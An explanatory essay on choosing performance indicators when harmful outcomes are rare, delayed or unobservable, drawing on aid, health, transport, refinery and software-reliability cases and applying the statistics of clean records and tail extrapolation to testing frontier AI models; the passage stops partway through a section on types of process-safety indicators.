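# Choosing performance indicators when outcomes are rare, delayed or unobservable, with application to frontier AI safety

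## What is a performance indicator, and by what criteria is one chosen?

A performance indicator is a quantity used to judge how well an organisation is doing at something. Railways publish the share of trains that arrive on time, hospitals the share of patients who survive an operation, and charities the number of children they have vaccinated. Most of the advice that governments, companies and aid agencies have written on choosing indicators uses a few criteria: the indicator should change when the outcome that matters changes, the organisation should be able to affect it, someone should be able to get the figures, and the figures should not depend on the organisation's word alone. This advice suits results that an overseer can count soon and often. Choosing an indicator is much harder when that isn't possible, as with some of the results that matter most, such as an explosion at a chemical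 plant or the catastrophic misuse of an AI model.

USAID's *Selecting Performance Indicators* (2021), a guide for staff of the American foreign-aid agency, says that indicators help to show how far a programme is progressing towards its objectives but cannot, on their own, explain why it is or is not progressing. This limit applies even where the results are easy to count.

### From inputs to outcomes

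Organisations can measure their performance at several points along a chain from inputs to outcomes. If a government wants its children to read, its inputs are money, bricks and salaries. Its activities are building schools and training teachers, and its outputs are the finished schools and the trained teachers. The outcome is children who can read. USAID distinguishes outputs from outcomes by control. Outputs are the immediate products of the work and are within the agency's control or influence, whereas outcomes are results that the outputs contribute to but for which the agency is not solely responsible.

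The World Bank's *Ten steps to a results based monitoring and evaluation system*, a handbook for officials in developing countries, offers a blunter test, which is to ask "so what?" of each result. If the question still needs an answer, as it does for a new school or a paved road, the result is an output. The handbook's worked example is oral rehydration therapy, a treatment for childhood diarrhoea. The inputs are trainers, supplies and funds, which are used to run a media campaign and train health workers. The outputs include 15 completed campaigns, 100 trained health workers and mothers who know more about the therapy. The outcome is better use of the therapy, which serves the national goal of fewer deaths among children under five. The World Bank observes that programmes commonly count the trained workers and assume that the improvement follows.

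This example calls use of the therapy an "outcome", but what matters for its own sake is the child's survival. It is clearer to reserve "outcome" for the result that matters in itself, and to use "proxy" for a quantity that people measure in its place because they expect it to move with the outcome. Use of the therapy is then a proxy for survival, and a good one if the therapy works and families use it properly.

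Every proxy depends on one or more assumptions that link it to the result, as USAID's definition states. For example, where income is hard to measure because families earn it from many informal jobs, surveyors can ask about consumption instead, assuming that people who earn more consume more. The World Bank suggests counting tin roofs or television antennas in districts too dangerous for household surveys, but warns that antennas may multiply because of drug money or because the district has just got electricity, as well as because incomes have risen. Its handbook also includes an old story about the Chicago Museum of Science and Industry, whose staff wanted to know which exhibits visitors liked best. They could not count the visitors at every exhibit, so they looked at where the floor tiles wore out fastest, which was in front of the hatching chicks.

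### Who uses the figures, and what for

The people who judge an organisation by its indicators differ in how much they can find out about it. A board of directors supervises the managers and can ask them for almost any figure. A regulator, a public body with legal powers over the organisation, sees what the law lets it demand and what its own inspectors find. Investors and the public mostly rely on what the organisation or the regulator publishes.

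Any of these overseers may want an indicator to learn what works and what is going wrong, to trigger a decision (as when a reading above some limit obliges a plant to shut down), or to reward and punish. British local transport is an example of the last use. *Selecting indicators for strategic performance management* (Marsden, Kelly and Snell, 2006) studied 16 local and regional authorities when the central government had tied their money to their targets. For 2006 to 2011, an authority could receive up to 25 per cent more or less than its indicative budget, depending partly on its performance.

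A measure that serves one of these uses well may serve another badly. Behn's *Why Measure Performance?* divides the uses more finely into eight managerial purposes (to evaluate, control, budget, motivate, promote, celebrate, learn and improve) and argues that no single measure suits all eight. *When Performance Measures are Counter-Productive* (Government Executive, 2016) uses school tests as an example. Pupils can spend only so much time on tests, so a test has to sample the syllabus. A sample is adequate for learning how the pupils are doing. But once the teacher's pay depends on the marks, the teacher has a reason to teach the sampled part and neglect the rest. This is one form of gaming, which means improving an indicator without improving what it stands for.

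People within a single organisation may also use the same figures for different purposes. *What is performance measurement for?*, an in-depth study of two public sector organisations in England, distinguishes "passive" use of performance information, to ensure compliance, from "purposeful" use, to improve services. Senior managers mostly combined the two. Tension was greatest between senior managers and the levels of the organisation where people used the figures only for compliance.

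An overseer should therefore decide how an indicator will be used before choosing it. Rough figures are often good enough for learning. A figure that triggers a decision has to be steady enough for people to act on it. In interviews, Marsden and colleagues found that local authorities were unlikely to act on one year's change in an indicator if the change might be a statistical accident. A figure used for reward or punishment has to meet the strictest requirements, because the organisation must be able to influence it honestly but find it hard to manipulate.

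### What the published lists have in common

Of the many published lists of selection criteria, the five compared here come from foreign aid, charity, customs, health care and transport. USAID's *Guidelines for Indicator and Data Quality* (1998) has the shortest, with four items: an indicator should be direct, objective, practical and adequate. The United Way of America, a network of charities, drew up a five-item checklist in 1996, which the World Bank reprints in its handbook. The World Customs Organization's *KPI Selection Criteria* (KPI stands for key performance indicator) has ten items. A table of *Frequently Used Criteria for Selecting Performance Measures*, which draws on work by Dudley and Rosenthal on American health care, has eight. Marsden and colleagues took six properties of a good transport indicator from earlier reviews and added that the set as a whole should be worth what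 it costs to collect.

| List | Relevance | Controllability | Data availability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAID, 1998 | Direct: tracks the result closely | No item | Practical: timely, at reasonable cost | No item on source; as few indicators as will suffice |
| United Way, in the World Bank handbook | Direct reflection of the outcome, sensitive to it and to little else | No item | Practical, cost-effective collection | No item |
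| World Customs Organization | Score changes when actual practice changes | An identifiable unit can influence it | Timely, obtainable, worth its cost | Independently verifiable; possibly several sources |
| *Frequently Used Criteria for Selecting Performance Measures* | Common or severe condition; informs about quality or efficiency | Providers could use it to improve care | Valid source, at a known cost | Only the cost of validating the data |
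| Marsden and colleagues | Outside the list: indicators should match the organisation's goals | Controllable | Measurable; shows change from year to year | No item on source; drop indicators that add too little |

All five lists include some version of relevance and data availability, and three include controllability. Independence is covered least consistently, and only the World Customs Organization plainly requires that an outsider be able to verify the figures. An overseer who used one of the shorter lists could meet every criterion on it and still end up with a figure that the organisation alone produces and nobody checks.

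Relevance is the degree to which a change in the indicator reflects a change in the outcome or its risk. The United Way checklist has the most useful wording because it requires an indicator both to respond when the outcome changes and to stay fairly steady when other things change. Television antennas fail the second requirement. USAID counts an indicator as direct if specialists widely accept it, if it makes sense on its face, or if a body of technical research supports it. The first two grounds are much weaker than the third, because a measure can look sensible to everyone, including specialists, without anyone having compared it with the outcome.

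Controllability is the degree to which the organisation or person being judged can affect the indicator. The National Academies' *Quality Measure Selection Criteria*, an appendix that collects lists of criteria from American and British health bodies, gives the fullest account of it. Where the measure is itself an outcome, such as deaths after surgery, the health system need only control some process that has an important effect on that outcome. Where the measure is a process, such as the share of patients who get a certain drug in time, the process must be substantially under the system's control and strongly linked to the outcome. The measure should also cover a period in which the system had control. Marsden and colleagues give exam results as an example of a poor indicator for a transport plan, because transport has only a small influence on them, even if buses do help some children get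 to school.

Indicators tend to become more relevant but less controllable along the chain from inputs to outcomes. For example, an agency controls its training courses almost completely but has hardly any control over the death rate it exists to reduce.

Data availability means that the figures exist, or that someone can produce them at acceptable cost, often enough to be useful. USAID advised that managers should normally have new data every year, and that the data should be no more than about three years old. It also advised that monitoring and evaluation together should cost between 3 and 10 per cent of a programme's budget, although it conceded that 10 per cent of its programme in Egypt, more than $80 million a year, would probably be excessive. Poor countries can sustain fewer indicators. According to the World Bank, Bolivia's poverty reduction strategy at first contained 157 national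 indicators, and the government cut them to 17 when it realised that it could not sustain a monitoring system for so many. The handbook also repeats a warning from Harry Hatry, an American authority on performance measurement, that agencies too often choose indicators because the data are easy to get, regardless of how important the indicators are.

Independence has two senses, which writers on indicators do not always distinguish. An indicator has independence of source if its figures come from someone other than the party being judged, and independence of content if it adds information that the other indicators lack. The published lists of criteria usually require less than full independence of source. The World Bank wants indicators to be "monitorable", so that an outsider could validate them, and the American National Committee for Quality Assurance, whose list is in the National Academies'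 appendix, wants them to be auditable, so that an audit would detect any manipulation. Under both criteria, the organisation may produce the figures itself as long as somebody else could check them, whether or not anybody does.

For independence of content, the same appendix includes a child health project's criterion that each group of survey questions should provide distinct information, even if the answers to different groups tend to rise and fall together. Marsden and colleagues apply a similar rule when they shorten a list of transport indicators. The World Customs Organization illustrates both senses of independence in a footnote, where statisticians can compare official crime records with a survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime. The survey does not depend on the police, and it also includes offences that no one reported to them.

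### A worked selection

The criteria conflict. USAID noted, for example, that data for the most direct indicator may be very expensive or arrive too late. Whoever chooses an indicator therefore has to weigh the criteria against each other. The obvious method, scoring each candidate on each criterion and adding up the scores, has a flaw that a small example shows.

Suppose the board of a hotel chain wants one indicator of fire safety. The outcome is the death or serious injury of a guest in a fire. The first candidate is the share of staff who have passed a short online fire-safety course, as certified by an outside training firm. The second is the share of fire doors and alarms that work when an outside engineer tests them without notice. A risk manager would call this a key control indicator, a sign of how well a safeguard works. The third is the number of guests killed or seriously injured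 in fires, taken from fire service records. The scores below are invented and run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). The independence score reflects only whether the source of the data is independent of the chain.

| Candidate | Relevance | Controllability | Data availability | Independence | Weighted sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who passed the course | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Doors and alarms that work | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.50 |
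| Guests killed or badly hurt | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3.25 |

The weighted sum is the total of each score multiplied by its criterion's weight, where the weights add up to 1. With a weight of 0.25 on each criterion, the online course scores highest. Its figures are cheap to collect and arrive every month, and managers can raise them to 100 per cent at will. Together these merits outweigh the fact that a certificate for completing a set of slides has almost no bearing on what happens in a fire.

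Giving relevance more weight helps less than the board might expect. If relevance gets 30 per cent and the other three criteria share the rest equally, the course still beats the tests of doors and alarms, by 3.57 to 3.53. The tests win only when the weight on relevance passes about 31 per cent. If the certificates were slightly more trustworthy, so that the course scored 5 for independence, that threshold would rise to about 36 per cent. The right weight therefore depends on which bad candidates are being considered, and a board that keeps adjusting the weights until the sensible measure wins has already chosen that measure on other grounds.

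A minimum score solves this problem. The board first excludes any candidate that scores below 3 for relevance, then adds up the scores of the rest. This eliminates the online course, and the tests of doors and alarms beat the injury count by 3.50 to 3.25. Health care bodies have also set minimum requirements. A working group of the US Department of Health and Human Services rated a measure on its other criteria only if a body of research showed that the activity being measured was effective. The Institute of Medicine was stricter when it chose leading health indicators for the United States, and required every candidate to meet all six of its criteria. Both rules are in the appendix from the National Academies.

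Any minimum level of relevance is somewhat arbitrary, and every candidate may fall below it. But if no measure is relevant enough, the board needs to know that, and a weighted sum would hide it by still ranking one of them first.

Independence of content matters when the board looks for a second indicator. A monthly alarm test by the hotel's own staff would mostly repeat the engineer's findings. The injury count is a weak indicator on its own, but it would add different information.

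There are more elaborate ways to combine the scores. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed, the people choosing compare criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9, and the weights are calculated from these comparisons. *Prioritization of key performance indicators* (2007) applies the process to indicators. Lee's *The Analytic Hierarchy and the Network Process in Multicriteria Decision Making* explains that the method is compensatory, meaning that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, so it shares the flaw of the simple sum. *Evaluating and selecting key performance indicators* (Carlucci, 2010) uses a later development, the analytic network process, which allows for dependence among criteria and indicators, and tests the model on a real case. These methods make judgements more orderly, and the hierarchy process tests whether the comparisons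 are consistent with each other, but judges who are consistent may still be wrong about which measure changes with the outcome.

The result in the example therefore depends on the scores for relevance, especially the 4 for the tests of doors and alarms. That 4 is an opinion, because hotel fires are too rare for the board to check it against injuries. If fires were as common as late trains, the board could compare its hotels, see whether those with more broken doors had more injured guests, and correct the score.

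### When nobody can check the proxy

An outcome is rare if an organisation will usually record no cases of it in the period over which an overseer judges the organisation. Fatal hotel fires and refinery explosions are examples. An outcome is delayed if it appears years after the conduct that caused it. Marsden and colleagues note that transport planners can forecast life expectancy but not measure it. A cycle path that opens this year may lengthen some lives, but the evidence will take decades to appear. An outcome is unobservable if it happens and the people who ought to count it do not find out. Customs officers, for example, know how much contraband they have seized but not how much they missed.

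In each case the overseer will need a proxy but will lack the usual means of checking it. To find out whether a proxy is relevant, someone has to compare it with the outcome, across many organisations or over many years, and see whether the two vary together. Staff at the museum in Chicago could not count visitors at every exhibit, but they could easily have counted them at five exhibits for a week and compared the numbers with the wear on the tiles. Surveyors who use consumption as a sign of income can likewise study a few hundred households closely.

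The hotel chain cannot check its indicator against outcomes in this way. Even with ten years of fire-door results, hotels where 5 per cent of doors fail and hotels where 30 per cent fail will probably have the same outcome record, zero every year. When the outcome is delayed, the comparison is possible in principle but comes too late for the decision at hand, and by then the organisation may have changed so much that the old relation no longer holds. When the outcome is unobservable, an organisation may have plenty of data and still be unable to make the comparison. Seizures at a border could fall because smugglers have given up or because officers are searching fewer lorries, and it is impossible to tell which from the seizure figures alone.

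These lists of criteria rely on being able to check an indicator against the outcome it stands for. USAID tells its staff that the relationship between a proxy and its result "should be researched and well understood", which assumes that there is a result to research. The World Bank advises managers to take at least three measurements before they drop or modify an indicator, to establish a baseline and a trend, but three readings of zero establish neither. Some criteria also count against measures of rare and delayed outcomes. The British National Health Service's list, in the National Academies' appendix, rules out indicators whose change will be too small to monitor. The American health-care table favours measures on which providers differ, but almost all providers will have the same clean record on a rare accident.

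Annual reporting also pushes organisations towards indicators that respond quickly. The transport officials in the British study had to show progress every year on outcomes such as accident rates and air quality, which chance strongly affects from year to year. They told the researchers they preferred indicators that respond in the short term. This was reasonable from their position, but it meant that the reporting schedule influenced which results anyone measured at all.

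When no check is available, the choice of indicator has to rest on an argument about causes. USAID advises its staff to write down the steps by which their work should lead to the result, look for the weak ones, and consider measuring there. Marsden and colleagues start from the intended outcomes of a transport strategy and replace those that nobody can measure with intermediate results that lead to them. They prefer results that affect several outcomes at once, such as traffic volume, which affects congestion, emissions and safety. They describe this as an intermediate step that doesn't replace a better understanding of the outcomes themselves, which seems right, since the causal links are assumptions until somebody tests them. Evidence for some of the links can come from places where people have observed the outcome more often, or from more frequent events on the same causal path, which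 writers on safety often call leading indicators.

Overseers of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face all three difficulties at once. A developer may publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out the safeguards required for particular model capabilities or risks. The safeguards are meant partly to prevent events such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon. Such an event would be rare, might be discovered long after the model's release, and might leave no sign of the model's role.

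## How much can a count of rare accidents tell an overseer?

When accidents are as rare as fatal hotel fires, most organisations will have the same clean record. An overseer can calculate how much such a record rules out, but over the few years for which overseers usually judge an organisation, it rules out very little.

### What a clean record rules out

The standard model of rare events is the Poisson distribution. Suppose that every hour at a chemical plant carries the same tiny chance of an explosion, and that an explosion in one hour makes another no more or less likely. The number of explosions in a period then depends only on their rate, λ, and on the exposure, n, which is the amount of activity in which the event could have happened. The average number is λn, and the chance of exactly k explosions is

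e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). The chance of no explosions at all is therefore e^(−λn). A plant that averages one explosion in ten years has a 61 per cent chance of five clean years, and a plant that is twice as dangerous has a 37 per cent chance. Five clean years are some evidence that a plant is the safer of the two, but only weak evidence.

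A clean record rules out rates so high that the record would be surprising. By convention, statisticians set the threshold for surprise at a chance of 1 in 20. Setting the chance of no events, e^(−λn), equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives λn = 2.996, or about 3. So if there have been no events in n units of exposure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

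Five accident-free years at one company give a bound of 3/5, or 0.6 accidents a year, so the record is compatible with an accident every 20 months. Fifty accident-free company-years across a sector give a bound of 0.06 accidents a year per company, or one in about 17 years, if the companies are alike and their risk is steady. Both figures are upper bounds rather than estimates, and the true rate may be far lower.

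The rule also applies to trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact version, in which 29 trials without a failure bound the failure rate below 10 per cent, 299 bound it below 1 per cent, and 2,995 bound it below 0.1 per cent. These bounds hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.

An overseer can't apply the rule without knowing the exposure. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' published zero and near-zero results and points out that a reported 0 per cent without a denominator may not mean exactly zero events. The denominators also differ in kind. One of OpenAI's results came from repeated attempts at a single task, whereas Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, so an overseer can't simply use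 either number as n in the formula.

A single accident is also hard to interpret. One accident in five years is compatible with any rate from about 0.005 to 1.1 a year (a 95 per cent interval), so it is weak evidence that a company is worse than its competitors. But it can refute a very strong claim. If a company calculates that its plant will explode once in 10,000 years, the chance of an explosion in the first five years should be 1 in 2,000. If the plant does explode in that time, the overseer should stop believing the calculation.

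### How long it takes to notice a change

Overseers often want to know whether an organisation is becoming more dangerous. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real change of a given size. Suppose a company has averaged one accident every ten years and its rate then doubles. The overseer knows the old rate, counts accidents from the day of the change, and raises the alarm if the old rate would produce a count that high less than 5 per cent of the time.

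| Years of counting | Average number at the old rate | Average number at the doubled rate | Accidents needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 38% |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% |

After ten years the overseer has only a 14 per cent chance of having noticed that the company has become twice as dangerous. The company has almost the same chance of getting through the decade without any accident. Researchers commonly aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, and reaching that would take about 91 years here.

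The overseer could lower the alarm threshold to two accidents in ten years. This would catch 59 per cent of companies whose rate had doubled, but it would also accuse 26 per cent of those whose rate had stayed the same. An annual bonus for a clean record would mostly reward luck, because a company would earn it in 90 per cent of years at the old rate and in 82 per cent at the doubled rate.

### Injuries, surgeons and self-driving cars

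Injuries at work are much more common than explosions, but their rate can still vary mostly by chance. American companies use the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which is broadly the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, or about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, used 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies to test how well statistical models fitted to past rates predicted later ones. They concluded that the rate was 96 to 98 per cent random, and that at least 100 months of data were needed before past rates predicted future ones reasonably well.

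The Poisson model explains much of this. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, but the 95 per cent interval around it runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If the company has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate will double, but chance could easily have produced the increase. Larger companies have the same difficulty. Hallowell and colleagues compare an imaginary company that has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours with another that has 24 in 6 million. The second has a lower rate, 0.8 against 1.4, but the figures don't establish a difference in safety. To report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours, which is a year's work for 150,000 people.

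The stated size of the data set, 3.26 trillion hours, is hard to believe because it implies that the ten companies employed about 109 million full-time workers. The intervals do not depend on this figure, since they follow from the formula, but the 96 to 98 per cent result warrants more caution. That result also does not mean that safety management makes no difference, because rates will also look random if the underlying risk at each company hardly changed.

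In 2013 the National Health Service in England began to publish individual surgeons' death rates. Kate Walker and colleagues tested in the *Lancet* whether these figures could identify poor surgeons. Using national data on heart surgery, hip fracture surgery, bowel cancer surgery, and the removal of the gullet or stomach, they calculated how many operations a surgeon would have to perform for a poor record to stand out. *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013), a summary by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that heart surgeons performed around 100 operations a year, but the typical caseload for bowel cancer was about 10. That bowel cancer caseload would have to be ten times as large to identify even six out of ten poor surgeons.

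Combining three years of data helped in some specialties. About three-quarters of surgeons then had enough heart or hip operations, but only 17 per cent had enough bowel cancer operations and 9 per cent enough gullet or stomach operations. Walker and colleagues warn of "false complacency", because patients may take the lack of a bad result as proof that a surgeon is good. According to PSNet's *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (2016), a later study of six procedures also found that surgeons with unusually high death rates would be hard to identify.

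A company deciding how much to test self-driving cars before selling them could use human drivers as the standard, as Kalra and Paddock did in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the American research institute RAND. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

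That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate to within 20 per cent. If that rate matched the human one, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. At the time of the study, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Injuries and crashes are more frequent, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers on those measures. The results therefore count against using test drives to establish a death rate before the cars go on sale, but not against test drives in general.

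### Software that almost never fails

Aviation sets some of the strictest safety requirements. Critical systems on civil airliners are supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, there is about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software meets such a requirement.

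They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for time t₀ without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore one half. To have the same chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

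Testing and repairing the program as it fails doesn't solve this problem. The most troublesome faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and engineers can only gain confidence that it hasn't by running the program for a long time again. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers might build software this reliable without being able to know it. One response is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Under British nuclear power guidelines at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

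The same limit applies to tests of AI models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any given testing budget, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the test prompts are. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million has a 99 per cent chance of passing a test of 10,000 prompts. A perfectly safe model would always pass, so a pass hardly distinguishes between them. If users send the first model a billion prompts a day, it will give about 1,000 harmful answers a day. Stricter scoring, which counts borderline answers as harmful, can raise the rate, perhaps enough to measure it, but someone still has to show that this broader category is a good proxy for the serious harm.

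### Pooling

The simplest way to get more exposure is to combine records. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, describes a "zoom effect", in which a death rate can be meaningful for an industry, or perhaps for a very large company, but is useless as a measure of safety at a single site, which may go many years without a death. Hopkins advises managers of such a site to count more frequent events, such as leaks. A regulator looking at the whole industry may still be able to use deaths. In the example of the doubled rate, fifty similar companies would supply the necessary 91 company-years in less than two years.

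But the regulator would learn only that the risk had doubled across the sector. If it doubled at one company out of fifty, the total number of accidents would rise by 2 per cent on average, and nobody would notice. Walker and colleagues recommend reporting surgery by hospital where caseloads are small, but this has the same drawback, because a hospital's average may be good even if one of its surgeons is bad.

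Pooling also depends on the companies being alike. If the fifty accident-free company-years came from ten companies over five years, the average rate is below 0.06 accidents per company a year, with 95 per cent confidence. But the same record is compatible with nine perfectly safe companies and one that averages 0.6 accidents a year, which is the upper bound that this company's own five years would have given. The pooled record tells the regulator more about that company only if the regulator assumes that it resembles the others.

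If several companies use the same component or software, one fault can cause accidents at all of them. Their records are then not independent, so fifty company-years without an accident may provide little more information than one company's accident-free years.

Risk must also be steady over time, which is unlikely when a technology changes quickly. If a company replaces its product every four months and each version has different faults, the record of the current version is never longer than four months. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 9 accidents a year. Records of earlier versions help only to the extent that those versions resemble the current one. Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between software products, or even between the problems they were meant to solve.

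### Using prior knowledge

Overseers usually know something about an organisation before they see its accident record, perhaps from inspecting its safeguards or studying similar plants. Bayesian statistics combines this prior knowledge with the record. In the version that Littlewood and Strigini use, two numbers, *a* and *b*, represent the prior belief about the accident rate, as if the overseer had already seen *a* accidents in *b* years. After a further *t* years with *x* accidents, the estimated rate is (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *t*).

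With little data, an overseer's estimate of the accident rate depends mostly on their prior knowledge. Suppose one overseer's prior knowledge is equivalent to having seen one accident in 50 years, and another's to having seen one in 5 years. Both then observe the same company for five years without an accident. The first overseer's estimate falls from 0.02 to 0.018 accidents a year, and the second's falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The second estimate has changed more, but it is still more than five times the first.

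For very reliable systems, the conclusion depends almost entirely on what the observer believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who concludes, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must already have given the program a 46 per cent chance, so the test added only four percentage points.

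Prior knowledge is still useful. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignored everything about a car except its mileage. Any developer would take many precautions, which give some reason for confidence before the car drives at all. The objection seems right, but the message also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. An overseer who uses a Bayesian estimate should therefore ask where the prior came from, especially if the company supplied it.

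The method assumes that the evidence behind the prior applies to the present case. A good record with earlier products offers only limited support. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and the observer started with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of success. The remaining 8 per cent chance of failure is far too high for a product whose failure would be a catastrophe. Even this figure assumes that the eleventh product resembles the first ten, and new technology makes that less likely.

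### Extrapolating from the tail

An overseer can estimate the chance of an extreme event before one occurs by measuring how severe less extreme events are and how quickly they become rarer as they get worse. Hydrologists use this method to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. It requires a measurement that varies by degree, so recording only whether an accident happened isn't enough.

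Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to AI models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so it may occasionally give a harmful answer to a query it nearly always refuses. The researchers call the chance of such an answer the query's elicitation probability. They measured it for a small set of queries, took the ten highest values, and fitted a line relating these values, on a suitable scale, to how rare they are. Extending this line gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

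They tested the method on queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. Using between 100 and 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In 72 per cent of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. The share rose to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that used all the observations. A tenfold error is large, but a test that only found no harmful answers in 900 queries would have given no forecast.

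Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, which took less computation than sampling many answers. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of about 1,000, whereas companies' models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend further, but nobody has checked this at that scale.

Other researchers have tried to make the rare answers easier to sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to correct for the alteration. With 500 samples, this can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 answers, all harmless, to show that the probability was no higher than that. However,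 each estimate covers only one query, so the overseer still has to know which queries people will send. The method may also miss kinds of harmful answers that the altered model rarely gives.

Tail extrapolation assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as past ones. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their simulated later queries from the same source, and did not study what happens when the two differ. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it improves. A new model may also fail in ways that its predecessor never did, and a line fitted to the old model's data contains no information about these failures. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast while people are using the model, so that it reflects what they ask. This would correct some errors sooner, but only after the developer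 had released the model.

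## Which more frequent events can stand in for rare accidents?

When accidents are too rare to measure safety by, an overseer can count more frequent events that resemble or lead up to them. Companies that ran refineries and gas plants used to judge safety mostly by worker injuries, and two explosions showed that this could badly mislead them.

In September 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins notes in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that the plant had an impeccable record on injuries that kept people off work but managed its major hazards quite poorly. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Before the explosion, the refinery's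 recordable injury rate had been a third of the industry average, low enough for BP to pay the whole workforce an extra bonus. The rate excluded deaths, and three people had died at the site in 2004, two of them in accidents involving the refining process.

Injuries and explosions mostly have different causes. Hopkins separates personal safety, which concerns falls, trips, electrocutions and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns the escape of toxic or flammable substances from the plant. Most injuries come from personal hazards, so the injury rate mainly reflects how well a company manages those. Airlines have long understood this distinction and don't use back injuries among baggage handlers to measure flight safety.

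An independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety, Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. The American workplace safety agency also relied on injury rates. According to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* (2007), the official investigators found that the agency had concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare catastrophes.

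BP already had a better indicator in its count of losses of containment, which are escapes of material from the refinery's pipes, tanks and vessels. The count rose 52 per cent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

The difference between these counts is too large to be plausibly explained by chance. Under the Poisson model, if the underlying rate had not changed, chance would typically make the two counts differ by about the square root of their sum, or 32 (one standard deviation). The actual difference was 208, more than six times as large, and chance would produce a gap that big less than once in ten billion comparisons. The 95 per cent interval for the true rise runs from about 34 to 73 per cent. Leaks may come in clusters, for instance when several seals from one bad batch fail, and would then vary more than the model allows. But even if their variance were ten times greater, the difference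 would still be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The calculation doesn't show why the count rose. The refinery may have processed more oil, although it would have needed about 50% more activity to explain the whole increase, and staff may have become better at reporting leaks. But other evidence pointed to real deterioration. A CSB press statement, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, describes audits and studies, beginning in 2002, that found serious safety problems at the refinery, including a lack of preventive maintenance and training. Executives in London received these audits and studies. The leak count was therefore a usable warning, but as Hopkins puts it, it was not a measure that mattered to BP.

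### Activity, test failures and failures in use

Leaks are one of many things a refinery could count, which Hopkins sorts into three types. Measures of safety activity, such as the share of alarm tests completed on schedule, show whether people have done the work meant to keep the plant safe. Measures of failures found in testing include the share of alarms that failed their tests. Measures of failures in use, such as the number of alarms that stayed silent when they should have sounded, show how often safeguards failed in normal operation.

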